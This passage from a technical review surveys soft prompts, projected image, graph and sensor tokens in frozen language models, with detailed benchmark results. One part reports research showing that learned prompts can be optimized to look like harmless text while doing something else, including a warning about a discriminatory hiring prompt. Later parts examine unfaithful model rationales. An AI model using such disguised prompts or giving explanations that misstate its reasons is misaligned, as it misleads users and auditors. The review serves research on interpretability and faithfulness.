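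ℓ′(p) = ℓ(p) + γ · dist(p, decoy),

where ℓ is the ordinary task loss, dist is the squared distance to the embeddings of the decoy text, averaged over its tokens, and γ was 0.01.

On the film reviews, accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the prompt's nearest words overlapped with the decoy text by 98% on average. In four of the five tasks, the overlap was at least 94% and accuracy fell by at most 2% in relative terms. One prompt for rating reviews on a five-point scale had a line of C++ code as its nearest words and was 50.5% accurate, about the same as the ordinary prompts. Prompts whose nearest words correctly defined the task did no better than those near irrelevant text. Larger models also lost less accuracy, with a loss of 0.2% at 1.5 billion weights compared with 1.2% at 124 million.

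Khashabi and colleagues' explanation for this is similar to the one from the toy model. Each word is the nearest neighbour of infinitely many vectors in a region of the space, and a deep network can respond very differently to vectors in the same region. They warn that a company could sell a prompt for ranking job applicants that discriminates against a minority even though its nearest words look harmless.

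But the researchers searched for these prompts deliberately. They started each one at the decoy text and added a term to the loss to keep it there, so the result proves that such vectors exist but is little evidence of how often ordinary training finds them. In a few of the imperfect matches, the stray word in the decoy was "terrible", which is useful for judging reviews, so even here the task seems to have pulled the prompts somewhat towards relevant words.

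For ordinary prompts the evidence is weaker. Khashabi and colleagues remark that the words nearest to these prompts seem irrelevant, and *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) notes that most claims rest on examples. *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* (Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, 2023) reports that learned prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language, so comparing them directly with words may mislead. But image vectors also lie in their own regions, and researchers could still read most of them with a better lens. Khashabi and colleagues compared prompts only with the input table, and the same comparison missed much of what was readable in image vectors. Krojer and colleagues suggest trying LatentLens on learned prompts. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva instead have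 the model describe a prompt from the prompt's representations inside the network.

The same effect appears in image systems. Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, trained 4,800 embeddings for 40 visual concepts in models that generate images, detect objects in them or classify them. In all three kinds of model, they found embeddings that worked but were close to unrelated words. One embedding whose nearest word was "cat" made the image generator draw a vase.

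A more recent experiment shows that the content of a learned vector depends on what is missing from the rest of the input. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes training one to three vectors on a frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, so that it detects objects in specialised images. When the researchers removed the object's name from the question, the trained vectors came to resemble image patches of that object. The resemblance disappeared when they left the name in, presumably because the vectors no longer had to supply the object's identity. In both cases, the words nearest to the vectors stayed close to the space character where training had started, as the gradient argument would predict.

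### Captions against a one-word task

Only Krojer and colleagues have measured how changing the objective affects readability in a system with an image encoder. They retrained their OLMo and CLIP system with one change at a time, then repeated the LatentLens test with GPT-5 as judge. They also counted how many of the five words for each patch matched those from the original system.

| Change | Readable image vectors, in percentage points | Words shared with the original, out of 5 |
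|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | +0.4 | 2.5 |
| One linear layer as projector | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | −2.5 | 1.8 |
| Language model also trained | +5.5 | 1.9 |
| "Top" or "bottom" task, language model frozen | −34.2 | 0.0 |
| "Top" or "bottom" task, language model also trained | −30.2 | 0.0 |

Replacing the original three-layer projector with a single linear layer made almost no difference, so the vectors' readability doesn't depend on a complicated projector. Shortening the captions, which originally averaged 167 words in nine sentences, also made little difference. Training with a new random seed replaced about half of the matching words, mostly with similar ones, so the captioning objective doesn't determine the vectors exactly.

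The large drop came when the system learned to answer "Where is [object]?" with "top" or "bottom". The share of image vectors that the judge accepted, averaged over layers, fell by 34.2 percentage points, from 72.3% to 38.1%, so the system lost nearly half of its readable vectors. This figure doesn't measure how well the system did the task or how much information its vectors held. It probably understates the loss of useful labels, because the words that still passed were generic and none matched the original system's.

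Krojer and colleagues conclude that readable vectors require a language-based task such as captioning. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the two tasks differ in more than language. A caption covers many things in the image, while "top" or "bottom" carries at most one bit of information. The vectors may have become less readable because the answers were not descriptions, or because they required so little information about the image. One-sentence captions are enough, so 167 words are not needed, but nobody has tested the range between a sentence and a single bit. A task with a thousand detailed labels would help separate the two explanations.

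A system could do fairly well by guessing an object's position from its name alone, because skies are usually at the top of a photograph and shoes at the bottom. But the questions varied, so the system may have had to recognise many objects to locate them. That would make the drop more striking, since the vectors would need to identify objects without resembling their names.

The test by Krojer and colleagues also kept the language head, and the model answered in words. They did not try a task head that outputs twelve activity probabilities, which has even less connection to the vocabulary. Their result suggests that vectors trained with such a head would be hard to read, but it comes from one language model, one encoder and one alternative task.

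Changes during training suggest that learning to caption makes the vectors readable. The projector started with random weights, and after 800 examples few image vectors were readable. After 8,000 examples, 67% were readable at the input and just after the first layer, compared with 17% in deeper layers. After 48,000 examples, about 75% were readable everywhere. Only the projector changed during training, so the caption loss must have moved its output towards the model's representations of words.

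### Does the encoder need earlier training with language?

An encoder pretrained on captions might supply readable vectors regardless of the later training objective. Merullo and colleagues compared encoders pretrained in different ways in their GPT-J system, which trains only a linear layer. BEIT had learned from images alone, by predicting hidden patches. NF-ResNet50 had learned to assign images to named categories, and CLIP had learned to match images with full captions.

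On NoCaps, a captioning benchmark, CLIP scored 43.9, NF-ResNet50 28.5 and BEIT 18.9 on a measure of agreement with human captions. An untrained NF-ResNet50 scored 5.0. The encoders also differed in the number of soft tokens per image, but BEIT had the most, so having too few tokens can't explain its low score.

In photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the captions named the right animal 59% of the time with CLIP, 43% with NF-ResNet50 and 13% with BEIT. The wrong answers were about equally close to the right animal for all three encoders, averaging about 0.8 on a similarity scale based on a dictionary's hierarchy of concepts. BEIT's vectors seem to have conveyed that an animal was large or lived in water, but often not whether it was a hippo or an elephant. Separate classifiers trained directly on BEIT's output also tended to do worse on fine categories, so the linear layer was not the only obstacle.

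Merullo and colleagues then tested a version of BEIT that had been further trained on image classification, and it scored 45.3 on NoCaps, slightly above CLIP. Training on labels had made the encoder's output much more useful to a language model, presumably because people have words for the labelled categories. Label training is therefore not a problem in itself, but a label such as "top", unlike "squirrel", does not force the encoder to separate things that language separates.

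These results are about captions, but LatentLens found a different pattern in the vectors themselves. DINOv2, which was trained without language, produced vectors about as readable as those of CLIP and SigLIP, even though its captions scored 4.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for the other two. Earlier training with language therefore seems to improve what the system writes, but it does not seem necessary for readable vectors as long as the projector learns from captions.

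The two studies may be consistent if DINOv2's vectors are readable but match only general words. On images of printed text, LatentLens finds the exact printed words in CLIP's vectors but only generic ones such as "screenshot" in DINOv2's. The judge would accept both kinds of word, just as it could accept "animal" for a hippo, so the percentage of readable vectors wouldn't reflect the difference.

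### Useful vectors without a link to words

A frozen language model can also usefully process image vectors when nothing in training connects them with descriptions. In *LM4LV*, Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) connected a frozen LLaMA2-7B to an image encoder trained only on images. They trained two linear layers, one into the model and one out of it, plus ten vectors that represented the task. The model received a damaged image as soft tokens and produced new vectors one at a time, which a decoder turned back into an image. The loss on the new vectors was their squared distance from the encoder's vectors for the clean image.

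On noisy images, the system reached an image quality of 26.8 decibels, compared with 23.1 for the noisy image itself and 20.0 when the encoder and decoder worked without the language model. An increase of 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error. The system could also rotate and flip images. With a language model whose weights were random, the output was meaningless, so the earlier training on text contributed something.

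The system does not match specialised tools. When it tried to deblur images, it left them further from the originals than the blurred versions were. A small network with a single transformer layer removed noise slightly better, although that network failed at rotation. More important for readability, the frozen model could process the vectors even though no training objective tied them to words. Zheng and colleagues evaluated the resulting images rather than the vectors, so we don't know whether a lens would have found suitable words for the vectors anyway.

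In *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied how training on labels changes a projector already trained on captions. They froze the fine-tuned language model of LLaVA-1.5 and trained the projector to name leaf diseases, textures, skin diseases or types of disaster image. To measure how much information the soft tokens contained about the correct class, they trained a separate small classifier on the projector's output before and after this training.

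The system's answers improved on all four datasets. For skin diseases, their F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) rose from 0.07 to 0.29. But the separate classifier's score fell by 20–30% on all four, including from 0.31 to 0.22 for skin diseases. When Verma and colleagues trained the language model as well, the answers improved much more and the classifier's score fell by 3–19%.

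When the language model was frozen, only the projector changed, so the projector must have caused the improvement. The study's conclusion that the language model identifies the relevant visual features even when frozen therefore goes a little too far. A better reading, which the study also gives, is that the projector learned to present the image in a form the frozen model could use. In doing so, it made the classes harder for another network to recover. The study did not test whether the vectors resembled words, but it shows that better answers can come with vectors that are less informative to an outside observer.

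The ankle system's projector also learns from descriptions first and from labels afterwards. In the linear toy model, training on the twelve activity labels would leave at least 4,084 directions of each soft token unchanged, so much of the readability could survive. The drop that Verma and colleagues measured after one pass through their data suggests that real projectors keep less of it. Applying a lens to the same sensor windows before and after the label stage would show how much is lost.

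## Do language models understand graph tokens or only match them to labels?

Besides examining the vectors, researchers can keep the soft tokens the same and change the question. A language model that treats the tokens much like words should be able to answer new questions about them. If it has only learned to match tokens to labels, it will keep giving the label. The most systematic tests of this kind use graphs, and most systems do badly on them.

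### How a graph becomes graph tokens

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them. In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the links are citations. In a communication network, the nodes could be routers and the links cables. The systems below also need text for each node, such as a paper's title and abstract or a router's description.

*LLaGA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to turn a graph, such as a set of linked papers, into tokens. A pretrained text encoder first turns each paper's text into a vector. To classify one paper, LLaGA lists that paper, ten papers linked to it and ten linked to each of those, for a total of 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 positions. It leaves entries blank where a paper has too few links. It also attaches a position code to each vector, so the list preserves which papers are linked. A projector then maps the vectors to graph tokens,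 which replace a placeholder in the written question.

Most of the other systems use a graph neural network as the encoder. One version, which Tang, Shi and colleagues (2023) describe in *GraphGPT*, computes

H⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(Ã H⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ W).

Each row of H is one node's vector, and Ã records which nodes are linked, counting each node as linked to itself. W holds trainable weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Each round mixes a node's vector with those of its neighbours, so after two rounds the vector contains information from nodes two links away.

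In *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested six systems. Four of them keep the language model fully frozen: LLaGA, GraphGPT, GraphTranslator and TEA-GLM. LLaGA trains only its projector. GraphGPT also trains only a projector, but adds a pretrained graph encoder, and one of its training tasks is to reorder shuffled paper titles to match the graph tokens. TEA-GLM, described in *LLMs as Zero-shot Graph Learners* (2024), first trains the graph encoder to align its output with the language model's token embeddings, then trains a linear projector.

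InstructGLM adapts its language model with LoRA and also describes the graph's links in words. GOFA is harder to classify. According to *ZeroGAR* (2026), it places trainable graph layers between the layers of a frozen language model. This combined model compresses the graph and its text into a fixed number of vectors and passes them to a second language model.

### Five instructions for one paper

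GTEval, a test by Zhang and colleagues, gives a system the same graph tokens with different instructions. Their example is the paper "HarDNN", about the reliability of image-processing networks. Its correct category is "Machine Learning", one of 40 categories in a computer science citation network.

| Instruction | Request | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Choose one of the 40 categories | "Machine Learning" and no other category |
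| Rephrased | The same request in other words | The same |
| Relabelled | Choose from a new set of broader categories | "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", with no other category, new or old |
| Reversed | Choose the least probable of the 40 categories | Anything except "Machine Learning" alone |
| Randomised | None: a sentence about ducks planning a concert in a park | No category name |

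The researchers wrote ten versions of each change with help from ChatGPT, and experts checked them. They then ran the six systems with their published weights. All scores are percentages of test nodes, but the reversed score covers only the nodes that a system had classified correctly under the original instruction:

Reverse = 1 − (nodes that still get their true category) / (nodes that got it originally).

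A system can get a high score on this measure without following the instruction. Choosing one of 40 categories at random would score 97.5%, and an empty answer would pass both the reversed and the randomised test. A low score is therefore strong evidence that a system does not follow the instruction, but a high score is only weak evidence that it does.

| System | Original | Rephrased | Relabelled | Reversed | Randomised |
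|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | 84.3 | 81.5 | 13.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| InstructGLM | 82.4 | 56.4 | invalid | 14.6 | invalid |
| GOFA | 70.0 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GraphGPT | 54.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 82.4 |
| TEA-GLM | 47.5 | 35.7 | 35.3 | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| GraphTranslator | 26.6 | 16.0 | 20.9 | 70.7 | 91.1 |

The figures are averages over different graphs for different systems, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons within a column.

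LLaGA is the most accurate system on the original instruction, at 84.3%, and rewording the instruction hardly affects its accuracy. With new category names, its accuracy drops to 13.5%. When asked for the least probable category, it repeated the correct one for about 97% of the nodes it had originally classified correctly. When the instruction was about ducks and didn't ask for a category, it still named one in 97% of cases, though the prompt still listed the categories. LLaGA seems to have learned a fixed link between graph tokens and category names that the instruction barely affects. GOFA handles new names well but does just as badly as LLaGA when the instruction is reversed or randomised.

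GraphGPT, TEA-GLM and GraphTranslator respond better to changes in content, but they are also more sensitive to rewording that should not matter. Some of their success on the reversed task may therefore come from unstable answers. In the 40-category network, rewording the question lowered GraphGPT's accuracy from 62.5% to 39.8%, so at least 36% of its correct answers changed even though the question's meaning did not. Reversing the question changed only 27.7% of them. InstructGLM often replied to the relabelled and randomised instructions with a blank or "yes".

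### Attacking the links

LLaGA's prompts convey the graph through graph tokens alone, whereas those of GraphGPT and TEA-GLM also include the text of the paper being classified. To find out which source matters, Zhang and colleagues changed the graph's links with an algorithm designed to cause wrong classifications. It could make as many changes around each node as the node had links.

An ordinary graph neural network's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 16.7%, and LLaGA's fell from 89.8% to 54.4%. GraphGPT's accuracy went from 49.7% to 50.7%, and TEA-GLM's stayed at 45.8%, so GraphGPT and TEA-GLM seem to classify papers mainly from their text. That would also explain why they follow new instructions better, since a frozen language model can already answer many kinds of questions about ordinary text. Their ability to follow new instructions is therefore little evidence that they understand graph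 tokens.

For TEA-GLM, this conclusion may hold only on graphs it was not trained on. *When Graph Tokens Sink* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) removed two of the model's five graph tokens at random, sparing those with unusually large activations. Accuracy fell from 56.7% to 44.4% on the citation network used in training, but by less than one percentage point on two other networks. The link attack used only networks that TEA-GLM had not trained on, so it could not have shown whether the model relies on its graph tokens when the network is one it was trained on.

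They also applied the logit lens to TEA-GLM's graph tokens and found mostly word fragments, punctuation and generic terms. From about layer 20, the first two tokens often decoded to "paper" in all three networks, with low probability. The logit lens was also the least successful method on image vectors, so these poor results may partly reflect the method. No published study appears to have tried LatentLens on graph tokens.

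### Present in the tokens, but not always used

The GTEval results could be explained by the encoder or projector discarding the information needed for other questions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues therefore examined each stage. On a two-dimensional map of LLaGA's vectors, papers from the same category clustered more tightly after the projector than before it. The researchers also trained separate networks to predict links. A network using the graph tokens did about as well as one using the encoder's output, and both did better than one using random vectors. The tokens thus keep information about both the text and the links, especially what is useful for classification.

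Next they measured attention in the first, middle and last layers of LLaGA and GraphGPT. Both systems gave a substantial share of their attention to the graph tokens. LLaGA gave the least attention to the words that distinguished the new instruction from the old, such as "least probable", while GraphGPT gave those words at least as much attention as the graph tokens. These patterns fit the two systems' scores, although attention alone does not show that a model uses what it attends to.

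In *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?*, Petkar and colleagues (2025) found that the language model sometimes adds little to the graph tokens. On two citation networks, a linear classifier trained directly on the tokens was nearly as accurate as the whole system. On four other networks, they kept the node's text but replaced the graph tokens with a soft prompt that contained no information from the graph. With Llama3-8B, the soft prompt reached 76.0% on the 40-category network, compared with 73.1% for TEA-GLM and 75.5% for another system, GraphToken.

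Classifying papers may be too easy a test, so Petkar and colleagues also wrote questions that require following links, such as finding the shortest route between two stations on an invented subway map. All the systems also received a description of the map in words. Adding graph tokens gave no clear advantage over a soft prompt, either on these questions or when the researchers tested the trained systems on computer networks. The computer network test is the closest of these to a real communication network, though its graphs were synthetic.

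In the most extreme case, the tokens hardly differ from one graph to the next. Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, studied G-Retriever, which gives a frozen Llama-2-7B one graph token along with a description of the same graph in words. The encoder's vectors for different graphs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, which rose above 0.99 after the projector. Replacing the token with the average token changed accuracy by less than two points on all three benchmarks. Replacing it with zeros lowered accuracy by 60 to 82 points, so the model needed a nonzero token but not one that described the graph. A learned constant that was not computed from any graph worked at least as well. Removing the description in words lowered accuracy by 19 to 51 points.

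Di Francesco and colleagues link the collapse to the shape of the projector and to the training objective. The loss rewards only correct answers, so if the prompt text already supplies them, nothing in the loss keeps the graph tokens distinct. The free directions in the linear toy model are similarly unconstrained. LLaGA's prompt has no such text, which is probably why its tokens stay informative.

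Training the encoder separately to give different graphs different vectors eliminated the collapse, but the model did not always use the new tokens. On one benchmark, a simple probe could partly recover the graph from the token, yet swapping tokens between graphs had no clear effect on the answers. On another, swapping them lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, which shows that the model was using them, but overall accuracy had dropped from 81.4% to 72.5%.

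### More instructions in training

One remedy is to train on more varied instructions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues retrained LLaGA and GraphGPT with rephrased and relabelled instructions, without adding any papers. On the three networks used for LLaGA, its score on relabelled instructions rose from about 16% to 89.9%, and its accuracy on the original instruction rose slightly, to 86.1%.

However, its reversed score fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, and its randomised score fell to zero, so it now answered every irrelevant sentence with a category. GraphGPT's relabelled score rose from 36.5% to 57.9%, but its reversed score fell from 47.6% to 27.7%. The extra training taught the systems the new names but not how to follow new kinds of instruction. It may have strengthened their tendency to name the correct category, since that was the right response in every training example.

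Other researchers have changed the training objective. *Toward Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models with Reconstructive Graph Instruction Tuning* (2026) argues that training on text answers alone aligns graphs with language only implicitly. In *Agentic Graph Token Reasoning*, Peng and Yang (2026) observe that a model given both text and graph tokens tends to rely on the text. They train the encoder and the language model together, and reward answers that stay consistent with the graph over answers misled by corrupted text.

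Peng and Yang's system is more accurate than earlier ones of similar size, but its language model is not frozen. At each step, the system specifies a part of the graph, such as a node's immediate neighbours, and receives new graph tokens. A person can see which part it specified, but not what information it used from the tokens.

### Describing the graph in words

If graph tokens are hard to use, engineers could describe the graph in ordinary text instead. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tried this by giving GPT-3.5 two kinds of prompt, one with only a paper's own text and one that also included text from its neighbours in the graph.

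| Prompt for GPT-3.5 | Original | Rephrased | Relabelled | Reversed | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper's text only | 66.8 | 67.8 | 60.3 | 89.6 | 97.5 |
| With its neighbours | 68.3 | 75.9 | 70.4 | 89.4 | 96.2 |

Language models given text prompts follow the changed instructions far better than LLaGA does, but they are less accurate on the original task. On one citation network, the newer GPT-4o reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for LLaGA.

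We can't tell from these results whether tokens or text are the better format, because the systems also differ in their language models and training. LLaGA uses the 7-billion-weight Vicuna, and general skill at following instructions could explain much of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o's advantage over it. But LLaGA's projector had trained on thousands of labelled papers, while the GPT models had no training on the task.

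Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphInfer-Bench*, compared accuracy more fairly. They trained LLaGA and a text-only system on the same examples, using Llama-3-8B with LoRA in both, so neither language model was fully frozen. The graphs came from six fields, and the systems had to infer things not stated in any single node.

| Task | LLaGA | Graph in text |
|---|---|---|
| Name the subject of a node with a hidden title | 21.8% | 55.0% |
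| Name the theme of a group of nodes | 27.6% | 76.6% |
| Find the node that does not belong | 6.6% | 39.0% |

With equal training, text was much more accurate than graph tokens on average, so the accuracy advantage of graph tokens in GTEval probably comes largely from training on the task. But the gap varied by field. On academic papers, LLaGA did slightly better than text at the first two tasks, but on patents it scored below 7% on both. Adding the titles of neighbouring patents beside the graph tokens raised its score on the first task from 6.3% to 49.7%, above the 36.6% for text alone.

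These graphs had at most 111 nodes, and the text described each node only by its title. Larger graphs or longer texts would soon fill a prompt, which is the main practical reason for using graph tokens. Nobody seems to have run GTEval on a text system trained for the task, so it is also unclear whether training makes such a system as rigid as LLaGA.

### From answers to explanations

GTEval scores a system's answers without collecting explanations, so it doesn't measure whether explanations are faithful. Chen and colleagues present LLaGA as interpretable because it can describe a node in words. Given the node for a paper on hand gestures, it wrote that the paper was about recognising gestures with neural networks. On the 40-category network, its descriptions had an average similarity of about 0.6 to the correct ones, compared with 0.22 between the correct descriptions of two random papers.

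The descriptions show that the tokens preserve a paper's topic. However, LLaGA had been trained to write such descriptions, with targets made from each paper's category and text. A user can learn from a description what the paper is about, but not which neighbour or part of the text led to the category. LLaGA could have learned description and classification as separate skills, in which case a good description would explain nothing about the classification.

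Peng and colleagues come closer to testing explanations, because they required their systems to justify each answer. On the task with the hidden title, LLaGA's rationales had an average similarity of 0.56 to reference rationales, compared with 0.85 for the text system. But another language model wrote the references, so the score measures how plausible a rationale is rather than how faithfully it reflects the way the system reached its answer.

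The experiment does suggest that learning to write rationales helps a system use graph tokens. When three graph-token systems were trained on answers alone, their accuracy on the first two tasks fell by tens of percentage points, while the text system's accuracy did not fall. This may be because a richer language objective forces more information through the tokens. But longer targets also give a system more to learn from in each example, which could explain the result equally well.

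The results still give us reason to distrust some of these models' explanations. If LLaGA names a category in reply to a sentence about ducks, we have little reason to expect it to explain its actual reasoning when a user asks "why?". The greater risk with GraphGPT and TEA-GLM is a fluent explanation that credits a node's neighbours for an answer that came from the node's own text.

Researchers could test for this by changing the links and the text separately and recording both the answer and the rationale, as others have begun to do with time series. If changing the links changes the rationale but not the answer, the links cited in the rationale were probably not the reason for the answer.

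## Do written explanations of sensor and time-series data follow the data?

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as the ankle readings. Explanations of time series are easier to check than explanations of graph tokens, because a short program can compare a sentence such as "the readings fall until halfway" with the numbers. Researchers have made such comparisons, and have also changed the numbers to see whether the answer changes, but mostly with systems without a trained encoder.

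### Two ways to teach a model about signals

SensorLLM, the ankle system, learns in two stages. In the first, the projector trains on descriptions written by a program, which finds where each series rises and falls and fills the results into sentence templates. These descriptions match the data because the program computed them from it. Li and colleagues asked five time-series experts to rate the trained system's descriptions of short windows on a scale of 1 to 5. Its average ratings on five datasets ranged from 3.1 to 4.7, compared with 1.7 to 2.4 for GPT-4o, which read the numbers as text. The comparison favours SensorLLM because GPT-4o had not trained on the templates, but the ratings suggest that SensorLLM's descriptions were mostly accurate.

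The second stage trains the projector and a task head on activity labels with the language model frozen, and the system may lose some of its ability to describe sensor data in the process. Li and colleagues tested the descriptions only after the first stage, so we don't know whether the finished activity recogniser could still describe its input. They could find out with little extra work by putting the language head back and repeating the questions about trends. As with LLaGA, though, a good description would not show what led to the label.

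The first stage improves the labels. When Li and colleagues skipped it, the F1 score fell from 61.2% to 45.0% on one dataset, and from 48.6% to 46.0% on the dataset where skipping it mattered least. The descriptions may have helped because they connect the signal with language, or only because the projector trained for longer. Training the projector for the same time on mismatched descriptions would distinguish between these explanations.

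*ChatTS* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) generates each training series from chosen attributes, so the correct description is known in advance. A program picks the attributes from a list of 4 trends, 7 seasonal patterns, 3 kinds of noise and 19 local events such as spikes, then builds a series with exactly those attributes. The model trains on about 105,000 such examples, then on about 29,000 that are more varied, mostly questions and answers written by a language model. Both stages train all the weights of the language model, Qwen2.5-14B, along with the encoder, a small network that turns each short stretch of a series into a soft token.

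On questions about the attributes of mostly real series, ChatTS reached an F1 score of 0.89. GPT-4o reached 0.61 when given the series as a plot, and the original Qwen2.5-14B reached 0.46 when given the numbers as text. ChatTS keeps its language head after training, so unlike SensorLLM, it can both answer a question and describe the series. But the test questions cover the kinds of attributes ChatTS was trained on and don't require it to give reasons.

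### What good reviews show

Two other systems are trained to write explanations. *LLaSA* (Imran, Khan and colleagues, 2024) connects a frozen motion-sensor encoder to the language model Vicuna through a trained projector, and adapts Vicuna with LoRA. A language model wrote most of the training answers after being given the correct activity label.

GPT-4o gave LLaSA's answers an average score of 72 out of 100, compared with 63 for GPT-3.5 and 76 for GPT-4o-mini. To judge each answer, GPT-4o received a reference answer, the sensor's position and the activity label. An answer about jogging could therefore score well by describing what jogging usually looks like, even if the signal in question looked different. In a separate study, 21 people ranked answers to ten questions, and LLaSA did about as well as GPT-4o-mini. Most of them had no experience with sensors, and some struggled to read the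 plots they were given.

There is better evidence that LLaSA's activity labels depend on the signal. On a dataset left out of its training, it scored an F1 of 0.65 at choosing the activity from a list, while none of the general-purpose models compared exceeded 0.25. The label was not in the prompt, so LLaSA must have got it from the sensor vectors. Imran and colleagues did not test whether the reasons it writes also depend on the signal.

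*OpenTSLM* (2025) reports a more expert review. One version of this system feeds soft tokens to a language model adapted with LoRA. The version that doctors reviewed keeps the language model's own weights frozen and adds trained layers between its layers. At the position of each text token, an added layer computes

x′ = x + γ · softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V,

where x is the hidden state, q is a vector computed from x, and K and V are computed from the sensor data. The softmax gives each sensor vector a weight, and γ is a trained number that controls how much of the weighted sum to add. If γ were zero, the sensor data would have no effect.

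Five cardiologists reviewed 84 of this version's rationales about electrocardiograms (ECGs), with at least two reviewers for each. They found the interpretation correct or partly correct in 92.9% of cases. Their ratings were positive for 85.1% of rationales on use of the patient's context, such as age, which the system could take from the written prompt, compared with 65.5% on recognising patterns in the ECG and 62.5% on clinical reasoning.

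On the full test set, the same version gave the right answer only 46% of the time. The two figures come from different samples, and "partly correct" is a generous category, but the difference suggests that a cardiologist can be satisfied with a rationale even when the answer is wrong. The training method may encourage such rationales. GPT-4o wrote the training rationales after seeing both a plot of the signal and the correct answer, so it was justifying an answer it already had. Without the answer, it read such plots poorly, with an F1 score of 10.8% on activity recognition.

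*OpenTSLM* calls the rationales a "transparent window into the model's reasoning". The cardiologists' review doesn't support this, because they compared the rationales with the ECGs and medical knowledge, not with anything inside the model.

### Changing the series

*Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether answers depend on the data by changing the series while keeping the question the same. It uses 2,600 questions from public benchmarks and covers four systems, all trained further on time series. TimeOmni-1 and Time-MQA read the numbers as text, TimeOmni-VL reads an image of the series, and ChatTS uses its trained encoder.

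Each question came with the original series and with six altered versions. The table gives ChatTS's accuracy on two of the six tasks, always measured against the original answer.

| Version of the series | Pattern recognition | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.9% | 62.5% |
| Values shuffled into a random order | 48.2% | 68.9% |
| Every value replaced by the average | 23.8% | 45.6% |
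| Random noise with a similar average and spread | 45.8% | 58.6% |
| Series from another question | 59.1% | 54.4% |
| Series removed | 59.2% | 54.4% |
| Every value set to zero | 23.8% | 45.6% |

Removing the time series changed 30.5% of ChatTS's answers on pattern recognition, but its accuracy barely changed (59.9% with the series, 59.2% without). About 14.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 12.8% from wrong to right, which nearly cancelled out in the score. Another 3.5% or so changed from one wrong answer to another, which does not affect the score. The similar scores therefore do not show that ChatTS ignored the series and answered from the question and options alone.

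Some of the changed answers might come from the unfamiliar prompt instead of the missing data, just as rewording a question changed many of GraphGPT's answers. But the prompt can't be the full explanation, because accuracy fell to 23.8% on the flattened series, which have the same length and format as the originals. Part of that fall may be reasonable, because a flat series has no trend or cycle, and a correct description of it gets no credit when the original series had one.

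Shuffling is the most informative test of the encoder. ChatTS rescales each series to between 0 and 1 and puts the original offset and scale into the prompt as text. Flattening a series changes both this text and the soft tokens, so either could have changed the answers. Shuffling changes only the order of the values, so the offset and scale stay the same. If the prompt contains no other statistics, the drop from 59.9% to 48.2% must come from the soft tokens. ChatTS therefore uses the order of the readings, although having the series gives it almost no net advantage over having none.

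A score can also suggest an ability that a model lacks. With the series removed, ChatTS answered "anomalous" for every item in the anomaly task and scored 54.4%, the share of series that were anomalous. The other three systems answered "normal" every time and scored 45.6%.

Chen, Ni and colleagues also looked at cases where altering the data changed the correct answer. For example, some questions ask which of two series has the larger range, and after flattening neither does. ChatTS gave the new correct answer in 82.9% of these cases and the old one in 6.1%. However, in 71% of them every series had become constant, which makes the comparison easy. When the series came from another question instead, ChatTS gave the new correct answer in 67% of cases and the old one in 16%.

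The model's training may not have directly taught it to change its answer when the data changes. The researchers searched 50 groups of similar training examples for pairs with the same question but altered data and a correspondingly altered answer. They found none, though they checked only a small part of the training data.

### Three ways for a rationale to go wrong

Answers that depend on the data can still come with bad explanations. Suppose the ankle system has a language head and answers "jogging". The window starts at −9.8, falls to −15.5 about halfway through and ends at −5.6.

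| Rationale | Problem | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| "The readings peak halfway through, as in a running step." | Wrong description: they are lowest there | Compare the sentence with the readings |
| "The readings go from −9.8 to −5.6, so they fall overall, as in a running step." | Invalid inference: the numbers are right, but −5.6 is higher than −9.8 | Check whether the conclusion follows from the numbers |
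| "The readings dip and then climb, as in a running step." | Unfaithful, if the dip did not influence the answer | Change the dip and ask again |

The third rationale passes the first two checks. A further test is to change the input. Suppose the system gives "jogging" a probability of 0.90. Shuffling the 32 readings, which destroys the dip but keeps their average and spread, lowers the probability only to 0.89. Replacing the variance stated in the prompt with one typical of standing still lowers it to 0.20. The answer came mainly from the stated variance, which the rationale didn't mention.

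These probabilities are invented, but when Li and colleagues trained SensorLLM without the mean and variance in its prompt, its F1 score fell from 61.2% to 49.6% on one dataset and by 1 to 3 points on the other four. On the first dataset, an explanation that mentioned only the signal's shape would probably leave out something important.

A wrong description of the data can still be faithful to how the model reached its answer. Suppose the encoder's vectors led the model to treat a dip in the readings as a peak, and it answered "jogging" for that reason. The explanation "the readings peak halfway through" would then correctly report why the model gave that answer, even though the data show a dip. This would help an engineer see where the system fails, but a test that only compares the explanation with the data would reject it without revealing the cause.

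Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, similarly separate the first two problems. Their method generates code that checks whether the patterns named in a rationale occur in the raw ECG. It also assesses whether the rationale applies medical knowledge correctly to those patterns. Neither part tests whether the patterns caused the answer.

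Some claims can't be checked against the data. If the ankle system added that the wearer was late for a bus, the readings could neither confirm nor refute it. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) uses the term "epistemic overreach" for explanations that make claims their limited sensor evidence can't support.

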